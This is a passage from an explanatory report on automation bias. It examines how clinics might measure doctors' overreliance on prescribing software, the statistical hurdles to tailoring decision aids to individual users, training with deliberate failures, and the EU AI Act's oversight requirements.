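In one experiment, 30 people named the animals in 100 pictures, either alone or with answers from a computer model or other people. The researchers degraded some pictures so that the best source of help depended on the animal. People made significantly fewer errors with a system that adapted the help to each user than with any alternative, including a rule based on ten other people's results, but only five people used each system.

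In the other experiment, 50 people answered 60 exam questions, and the personalised system did no better than always showing a language model's answers. Most of these people did better with the model on most subjects, which left little to personalise. In simulations too, Bhatt and colleagues found that personalising had a significant advantage only for users who needed different help with different cases.

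*Automation Bias*, Gadala's (2017) doctoral thesis at City, University of London, reports an experiment on tailoring a spell checker's setting to the user's ability and the difficulty of the case. The setting and the user's ability could easily interact, because a poor speller may be less able to dismiss a sensitive checker's false alarms. Gadala defines automation bias broadly, as decision errors that people make with a tool but would not make without it. A designer using that definition would also need to know how each user spells unaided.

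### Estimating one person's overreliance

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the right answers. A clinic's software would have to estimate how often a particular doctor follows wrong advice, based on a small number of mistakes, many of which nobody has noticed.

Suppose the software has made eight mistakes that the clinic knows about, and the doctor accepted six of them. The observed rate is 75%, but eight cases are too few to take at face value. A common solution is to combine them with a starting assumption, called a prior. A Beta(2, 2) prior treats the doctor as having already accepted two wrong suggestions and rejected two, so the estimate begins at 50%. After the eight real cases it is

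(2 + 6) / (4 + 8) = 8/12, or about 67%.

The 95% interval around this estimate runs from 39% to 89%. There is an 89% chance that the doctor follows more than half of the wrong advice, but the doctor could be much more or much less reliant than average.

If the software is wrong in 5% of cases, it will make about eight mistakes in 160 cases. Narrowing the interval to about ten percentage points on either side would take around 80 mistakes, or 1,600 cases. A doctor who writes 40 prescriptions a day would reach 160 cases in four days but would need eight working weeks to reach 1,600, and the doctor's habits may have changed by then.

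The software also has to learn which suggestions were wrong, because a person's overall acceptance rate is very little guide to how well they catch errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, stresses the need to examine performance case by case. Suppose two doctors each accept 95% of correct advice, but one follows two thirds of the wrong advice and the other only one third. If 5% of the advice is wrong, they accept 93.6% and 91.9% of all advice, a difference of fewer than three acceptances over 160 cases.

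A clinic could speed this up by setting the software to give wrong advice on test cases with known answers. Eight of these would fit into one training session. The patients would have to be fictional, and doctors who knew that might check more or less carefully than usual. The planted mistakes would also have to be about as hard to spot as real ones.

Mixing the eight test cases into 160 ordinary ones would double the number of mistakes the doctor encountered. In the life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, people who saw an early failure were less likely to follow the aid's later mistake. The test could therefore reduce the overreliance it was meant to measure. That would be good for patients, but the estimate would be out of date by the time the software could use it.

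Waiting for real outcomes avoids planted mistakes but has other problems. Bleeding from a dangerous pair of drugs may take weeks to appear, and most patients who take the pair may never bleed. If a false warning leads the doctor to withhold a safe drug, nobody may ever discover the mistake. Bhatt and colleagues' system needs immediate feedback on whether each answer was right, and they leave delayed feedback to future work.

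The mistakes the clinic discovers may also be unrepresentative. When the doctor rejects wrong advice, the clinic may look into the disagreement and confirm the mistake. When the doctor accepts it, there is no disagreement to look into. Suppose the clinic discovers both mistakes that the doctor rejected but only two of the six that the doctor accepted. The estimate would then be (2 + 2)/(4 + 4), or 50%, instead of 67%, so the software would underestimate the doctor's overreliance.

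Language models make it even harder to say what counts as a mistake. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. A doctor might accept a sound diagnosis and ignore bad dosing advice in the same reply. To tell whether the doctor relied on right or wrong advice, the software would have to separate the claims and record what the doctor did with each.

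### Why withholding advice can increase reliance on it

Adaptive systems often work by showing less advice, but people tend to follow advice more when they see it less often. Noti and Chen call this the scarcity effect. Their best evidence comes from the group that saw the algorithm's estimate at random times. Those who happened to see it less often were more likely to adopt it exactly (ρ = −0.23).

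The difference between groups was much larger. When people's first estimate differed from the algorithm's, those shown its estimate at random times adopted it in 68% of the cases where they saw it, compared with 31% for those who always saw it. The random group saw it in only about a third of cases, so they adopted it in roughly 23 of every 100 disagreements, compared with 31 for the other group. Showing about two thirds less advice therefore reduced how often people adopted it by only about a quarter. These figures include both good and bad advice.

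Noti and Chen suggest that people get used to constant advice and value scarce advice more, but they did not test these explanations. People may also have assumed that they received advice because their first estimate was poor. That assumption would be reasonable with a selective system, but it was false for the random group.

Swaroop and colleagues found a similar pattern without time pressure. People over-relied more on advice shown with the puzzle if they got it only as part of the random mixture (p = 0.001), though the constantly changing help may also have contributed. Under time pressure, getting this advice less often had no significant effect on over-reliance, perhaps because people in a hurry were already relying heavily on it.

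Because of the scarcity effect, the family doctor's 67% overreliance rate, measured while the software shows all its advice, may be too low once the software starts to show less. The software would have to measure the rate again after each change, and any wrong advice it still showed could do more harm than before.

Prescribing software has another problem, because doctors treat the absence of a warning as a sign that the drugs are safe. If the software withholds a true warning because a doctor usually spots that interaction unaided, the doctor may stop looking for it. Asking for the doctor's decision before showing any advice would avoid this, but it takes time. In Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, it added about 14 seconds to each puzzle when people were under time pressure.

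## Why designing for individual differences is hard

Tailoring an aid to its users is worthwhile only if it prevents more errors than one good design for everyone. Comparing the tailored aid with a clinic's existing software is too easy a test, because a better single design might improve on that software just as much.

### What tailoring can gain

The gain from tailoring is how much more accurate a clinic would be if each doctor used the design that suits them best than if all of them used the best single design. If one design is best for every doctor, the gain is zero, however much the doctors differ in other ways. A gain therefore requires a crossover interaction, in which different designs are best for different doctors.

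Suppose a clinic has equal numbers of two types of doctor and can buy its prescribing software in two designs, with these invented error rates:

| | Design A | Design B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type 1 doctors | 20% | 12% |
| Type 2 doctors | 8% | 12% |
| All doctors | 14% | 12% |

The best single design is B, with 12% errors. Perfect tailoring, which gives B to type 1 and A to type 2, lowers the average to 10%.

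A real clinic would have to work out each doctor's type from a questionnaire, a test or past behaviour. If it sorts doctors correctly with probability *p*, the average error rate in percent is

½[12*p* + 20(1 − *p*)] + ½[8*p* + 12(1 − *p*)] = 16 − 6*p*

This is below 12 only when *p* is more than two thirds. The threshold is high because type 1 doctors make eight more errors per 100 decisions with design A than with B, while type 2 doctors make only four fewer. Giving some doctors A therefore reduces the clinic's total errors only if more than two type 2 doctors get it for every type 1 doctor who does.

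How well a trait sorts people depends on its correlation with whatever makes one design suit them better. Suppose this is an underlying tendency that varies smoothly between doctors, and that the upper half are type 2. The clinic measures a trait and gives design A to everyone above the median. If the trait and the tendency follow a bivariate normal distribution (both are bell-shaped and the relationship between them is linear), then

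*p* = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

where *r* is their correlation and the arcsine is in radians.

| Correlation (*r*) | Doctors sorted correctly | Errors with tailoring | Errors with B for everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 13.0% | 12% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 12.4% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 12.0% | 12% |
| 0.7 | 75% | 11.5% | 12% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 10.9% | 12% |

Tailoring does harm if the measure used to assign designs has a correlation of only 0.3 with which design works best for each person, and even at 0.7 it achieves only about a quarter of the possible gain. In the study by Pitts and colleagues, need for cognition correlated at 0.371 with appropriate reliance. If it predicted the best design equally well, it would sort about 62% of doctors correctly, which is too few. Past behaviour might do slightly better, since about 68% of the people in Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment stayed in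 the same half of the group for overreliance throughout a 20-minute session. However, a measure that identifies who over-relies may not predict which design would help them.

The threshold depends on the error rates. If each type made errors in 10% of decisions with its own design and 20% with the other, any test better than chance would help. A more cautious clinic could give design A only to doctors whose scores make them at least twice as likely to be type 2 as type 1. At a correlation of 0.3, that would be the top 8.5% of scorers. Errors would fall from 12% to about 11.95%, or five fewer in 10,000 decisions. The clinic would have to know all the error rates to find the right cut-off.

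### Measuring people and their errors

Short questionnaires lower *p*. Suppose a trait has a true correlation of 0.6 with the underlying tendency, enough to sort 70% of doctors correctly. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.6, its scores correlate with the tendency at only about 0.46 (0.6 × √0.6). The clinic would sort 65% correctly and do slightly worse than by giving everyone B. Traits whose effects change with pressure or fatigue lower *p* further.

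Researchers also measure each person's errors coarsely. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, each person saw only three meals with wrong advice per design. If everyone had the same 48% chance of following wrong advice, about 14% of people would follow none of it and 11% would follow all of it, so about a quarter of participants would look like extreme cases by luck alone.

Finding out which design suits one person is even harder, because it requires comparing two such rates. If a person sees three cases of wrong advice with each design and has a true rate near 50% for both, the difference between the two measured rates has a standard error of about 41 percentage points.

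Studying groups averages out some of this noise, but showing that a design affects two groups differently takes many people. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), the statistician Andrew Gelman explains why. Suppose *N* people each use one of two designs, each group is split evenly between the designs, and scores have a standard deviation of *σ*.

1. The main effect, or average difference between the designs, compares two sets of *N*/2 people. Its standard error is √(*σ*²/(*N*/2) + *σ*²/(*N*/2)) = 2*σ*/√*N*.
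2. The interaction is the difference between the effects in the two groups, so it involves four sets of *N*/4 people. Its standard error is √(4*σ*²/(*N*/4)) = 4*σ*/√*N*, which is twice as large.
3. If the interaction is half the size of the main effect, it is only a quarter as large relative to its standard error.
4. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the study needs 4² = 16 times as many people to detect the interaction equally reliably.

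A study with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect would have only a 10% chance of detecting that interaction. If it did find a significant interaction, the estimate would be more than three times too large on average.

The figure of 16 does not apply to crossovers, where the effects in two groups have opposite signs. In Gelman's main example, a treatment has an effect of 25 in one group and 15 in the other, so everyone should get it. With two equal groups, a crossover requires an interaction more than twice the main effect, and detecting one that large takes no more people than detecting the main effect. The figure does imply that a study just large enough to compare two designs will usually provide little information about moderate differences between users in the designs' effects.

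Imperfect sorting makes a real crossover much harder to find. In the clinic example, design B lowers errors by eight points for type 1 and raises them by four for type 2, an interaction of 12 points. If researchers use a trait that sorts only 60% of people correctly, each group will contain both types, and B will lower errors by 3.2 points in one group and 0.8 in the other. The measured interaction is 2.4 points, a fifth of its true size, so detecting it takes 25 times as many people. The crossover also disappears because B lowers errors in both groups, so the researchers would be right to recommend B for everyone unless they found a better test.

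Many studies in psychology are too small to reliably detect typical interactions. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* examined 159 studies from influential journals and found that their median chance of detecting an interaction of typical size was 18%. Researchers can improve the odds without recruiting more people by testing each participant in more than one condition. In the paper's simulations, this increased the chance of detection by 75%. In a study of prescribing software, for example, each doctor could use both designs with different patients, provided that habits from one did not carry over to the other.

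Small studies still report many interactions. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, suggests that the most common reason may be that researchers try several analyses until one gives a significant result. In its example, a researcher gets a disappointing result, splits participants at the median of their fathers' ages and finds a p-value of 0.048. Researchers who study decision aids have many chances to do the same, because a single session can collect a dozen traits and several measures of reliance. A designer should therefore want any promising match between aid and user to be repeated with new people, using the same trait and cut-off.

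### The "rabbit hole" of personalisation

Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, studied how much users' characteristics matter when an AI explains its decisions. Their 149 participants acted as moderators for a social media company and had 20 minutes to review up to 100 comments that an AI had labelled toxic or non-toxic. For each comment, the screen highlighted the ten words that had most influenced the label and showed their weights in a bar chart. Participants could correct the label, change a word's weight or add words the AI should have considered.

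The researchers recorded eight characteristics: age, gender, experience with AI and the Big Five personality traits. They compared these with four outcomes:

- **Engagement** with the task of finding wrong labels.
- **Perceived understanding**, which people rated themselves.
- **Actual understanding**, from a 12-question test worth up to 15 points.
- **Trust** in the system.

Only age and openness to experience were clearly related to any outcome, which in both cases was actual understanding. Older people scored lower, by about 0.055 points per year in the analysis that included personality, so a 40-year age gap corresponds to roughly two points out of 15. People higher in openness also scored lower, by about half a point for each point on a seven-point scale. Age and the five personality traits together explained about 11% of the variation in understanding.

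The result for openness is doubtful. Eight characteristics and four outcomes make 32 combinations. If none of them were related and the tests were independent, there would be an 81% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. A strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.0016. Openness did not meet that threshold (p = 0.026), and age met it in one analysis (p < 0.001) but not in the one that included personality (p = 0.005). The personality questionnaire also had only ten items, and Nimmo and colleagues acknowledge that it measures openness less robustly than the other traits.

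Nimmo and colleagues conclude that ordinary users may be more alike than different, and ask whether research on personalised explanations is leading into a "rabbit hole". They think convenience explains much of the interest. Recruitment platforms supply data on age, gender and even personality, so researchers use them. When one system does better than another, differences between users are an easy explanation, and each published study encourages others. Nimmo and colleagues would prefer designers to improve the interaction for everyone and study larger differences, such as those between data scientists, experts in the subject and regulators.

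They also point out that a designer can know which characteristic matters without knowing what to do about it. If older users understand an explanation less well, someone still has to come up with a version they understand better. That version might help younger users too, and then the designer wouldn't need to know a user's age.

The study supports scepticism about these characteristics, but it could not test tailoring. Everyone saw the same kind of explanation, so it could not show whether different designs suit different users or whether tailoring would reduce errors. The eight characteristics did not include need for cognition, and the study could not show much about expertise because nearly everyone reported little experience with AI.

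### Obstacles in the workplace

A trait that passed these tests in a laboratory would still have to work in a clinic where staff come and go. Earlier estimates suggested that software might need eight working weeks of prescriptions to get a reasonably precise measure of one doctor's overreliance. A locum who stays for two weeks would leave before the software had enough data. A questionnaire is quicker, but the clinic would have to give it to every newcomer and repeat it as people gained experience.

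On a shared workstation, a doctor may prescribe while a colleague is logged in, and the software then applies the colleague's settings. Suppose the clinic matches 75% of its doctors to the right design, which in the example lowers errors from 12% to 11.5%. If a third of prescriptions are made under another doctor's login, those get the right design only half the time, by chance. The share of all prescriptions made with the right design then falls to two thirds, and the gain disappears. Different versions also make it harder for colleagues to help one another. A doctor who is used to seeing the evidence beside every warning might misread a colleague's screen that shows it only on request.

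Every version of a safety-critical aid needs testing, and three settings with two options each produce eight versions. To be 95% confident that users of one version miss fewer than one dangerous drug pair in 1,000, a manufacturer would need about 3,000 test cases without a miss. Testing all eight versions separately would take about 24,000 cases, and an update could require repeating them. If a patient were harmed, investigators would also have to find out which version the doctor was using.

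Tailoring by personality also requires the clinic to hold information that its staff may not want to share. Under EU data protection law, a named doctor's score is personal data, and a doctor may find it hard to refuse an employer's request for it. A score collected to choose a display could later influence a promotion. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) lists several common strategies for reducing bias, including testing people's susceptibility to it before selecting them for a role. A clinic with such scores might find it simpler to use them to select doctors than to tailor displays.

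Doctors who worry about how their employer might use their questionnaire scores have a reason to give flattering answers. They can easily guess how an employer would want them to respond to the statement "Thinking is not my idea of fun". Such answers would make the questionnaire less accurate and tailoring less useful. A clinic could reduce the risk by keeping scores on the doctor's own device and letting the doctor delete them, but then it could not easily check whether tailoring worked.

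Tailoring can also be unfair. In the example, both types of doctor make errors in 12% of cases when everyone uses design B. Perfect tailoring lowers the rate to 8% for type 2 doctors and leaves it unchanged for type 1. If the clinic sorts 75% of each type correctly, the error rate is 9% for type 2 doctors but 14% for type 1, because a quarter of type 1 doctors now have the design that suits them badly. The average error rate falls, but patients of type 1 doctors are less safe than before.

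Buçinca and colleagues checked for a related problem, which public health researchers call intervention-generated inequality. A measure causes it by mainly helping people who were already better off, widening the gap even if everyone benefits. Across all the meals, people high in need for cognition got both choices right 44% of the time with plain explanations, compared with 25% for people low in it. With cognitive forcing, the figures were 43% and 21%. The gap grew by three points, but neither group's change was significant, and the evidence that forcing reduced overreliance unequally is also weak. Checking is still worthwhile because an average can hide a group that an aid serves badly.

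A clinic could try to narrow such gaps by giving more help to the doctors who need it most. But if that help slows the software, those doctors will see fewer patients or work longer hours because of a test score. Age had the strongest result of the characteristics in Nimmo and colleagues' study, but using it to decide who gets help would be especially awkward, since many countries restrict employers from treating staff differently by age.

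### Alternatives that need no profile

A new design that lowered errors to 10% for both types of doctor would do as well as perfect tailoring in the example, and no one would have to sort the doctors by type. One change can help different users, as cognitive forcing did in the meal experiment.

A plausible improvement can also fail. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), 93 people, most of them psychology students, used an AI dashboard to pick the best five of ten job applicants for each of two positions. Half saw a single percentage score for each applicant on the opening screen. The others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality, which the researchers expected to encourage more careful checking.

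People with the separate ratings spent longer on the opening screen but did not check the underlying details significantly more. They chose an average of 4.28 and 4.43 suitable applicants in the two tasks, compared with 4.17 and 4.26 for people with the single score. Neither difference was significant. Kupfer and colleagues still advise designers to avoid the single score, which goes beyond their results on accuracy. But the task may have been too easy to reveal a benefit, since both groups averaged more than four out of five.

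**Letting users choose** avoids personality tests, but it still sorts people between designs. If doctors' preferences are unrelated to which design suits them, half will choose the one that suits them less, and errors in the example will be 13%, higher than if everyone used B. Doctors could even tend to prefer the design that suits them less, as happened in the meal experiment. Choice is safer for features that don't affect checking, such as text size, or among designs that have all passed the same tests.

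**Training with deliberate failures** has better evidence. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system with an aid that detected and diagnosed faults. All the students learned that the aid could fail. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter told them how many faults they had caught.

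The 23 students in the analysis then worked for 100 minutes. The aid handled nine faults correctly before it missed one. At that point, 80% of the students who had only heard about failures made an omission error, compared with 18% of those who had experienced them. When the aid missed another fault later, the rates were 22% and 18%. The students who had only heard about failures seem to have learned from the first miss, but in a clinic, an error on that first miss could kill a patient.

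The training had no effect on commission errors. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, about three quarters of the students in each group followed it. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite pattern. In that experiment, training with wrong diagnoses made students check later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not look harder for problems when the aid reported nothing. A clinic should therefore train its doctors with both missing and false warnings.

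*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The experiment by Bahner and colleagues is consistent with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since 18% of the trained students still missed the first unreported fault. The experiment was small, and it tested students on the day they trained, so it does not show how often doctors would need a refresher. But a clinic can give everyone the same training without having to predict who will benefit.

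**Warnings about errors** are easier to provide and apparently less effective. In the hiring experiment, Kupfer and colleagues told one group that similar systems had made mistakes and that participants needed to check all the relevant information. Another group read that they were legally responsible for the decision and would have to answer questions about their reasoning. A control group received only basic instructions. In each task, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title.

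People who read about errors checked more than the control group on 4 of 18 measures. In the first task, they opened an average of 15 pages of detailed ratings, compared with 8. They also rated their own decisions more highly, but they did not choose significantly more suitable applicants in either task. Stressing responsibility had no significant effect on checking or accuracy.

Across all participants, those who opened more of the detailed pages in the first task also tended to make better choices (r = 0.49). But a warning that led people to open more pages did not detectably improve their choices. Careful people may both check more and choose better, in which case prompting others to open the same pages won't make them equally accurate. The medical students who prescribed for fictional patients received a similar warning about alerts, but most still followed the incorrect ones.

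### What the EU AI Act requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes the 2026 amendments, the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output and override it. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must also enable them "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. The article does not require providers to measure anyone's personality or tailor the system to individual users.

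These rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. *Article 14*, an annotated copy of the law, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, for example in hiring or education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The later date would apply to prescribing software if it counted as high-risk because it was a medical device.

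Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may treat the duty as only requiring them to tell users that automation bias exists. The hiring experiment suggests that such a notice might increase checking without improving decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because the article requires effective oversight, providers should have to take measures that reduce the bias. They also want the technical standards that accompany the law to refer to current research on how people work with AI.

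The law also divides responsibility in a way that does not match the causes of the problem. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the clinic controls workload, training and the choice of staff. The Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and support, but it mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties. Laux and Ruschemeier think the clinic's duties plausibly include raising awareness of automation bias too.

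Enforcement will be difficult because one bad decision rarely proves automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could look at what a doctor had learned about automation bias and whether time stamps show the doctor approved the advice too quickly to have checked it.
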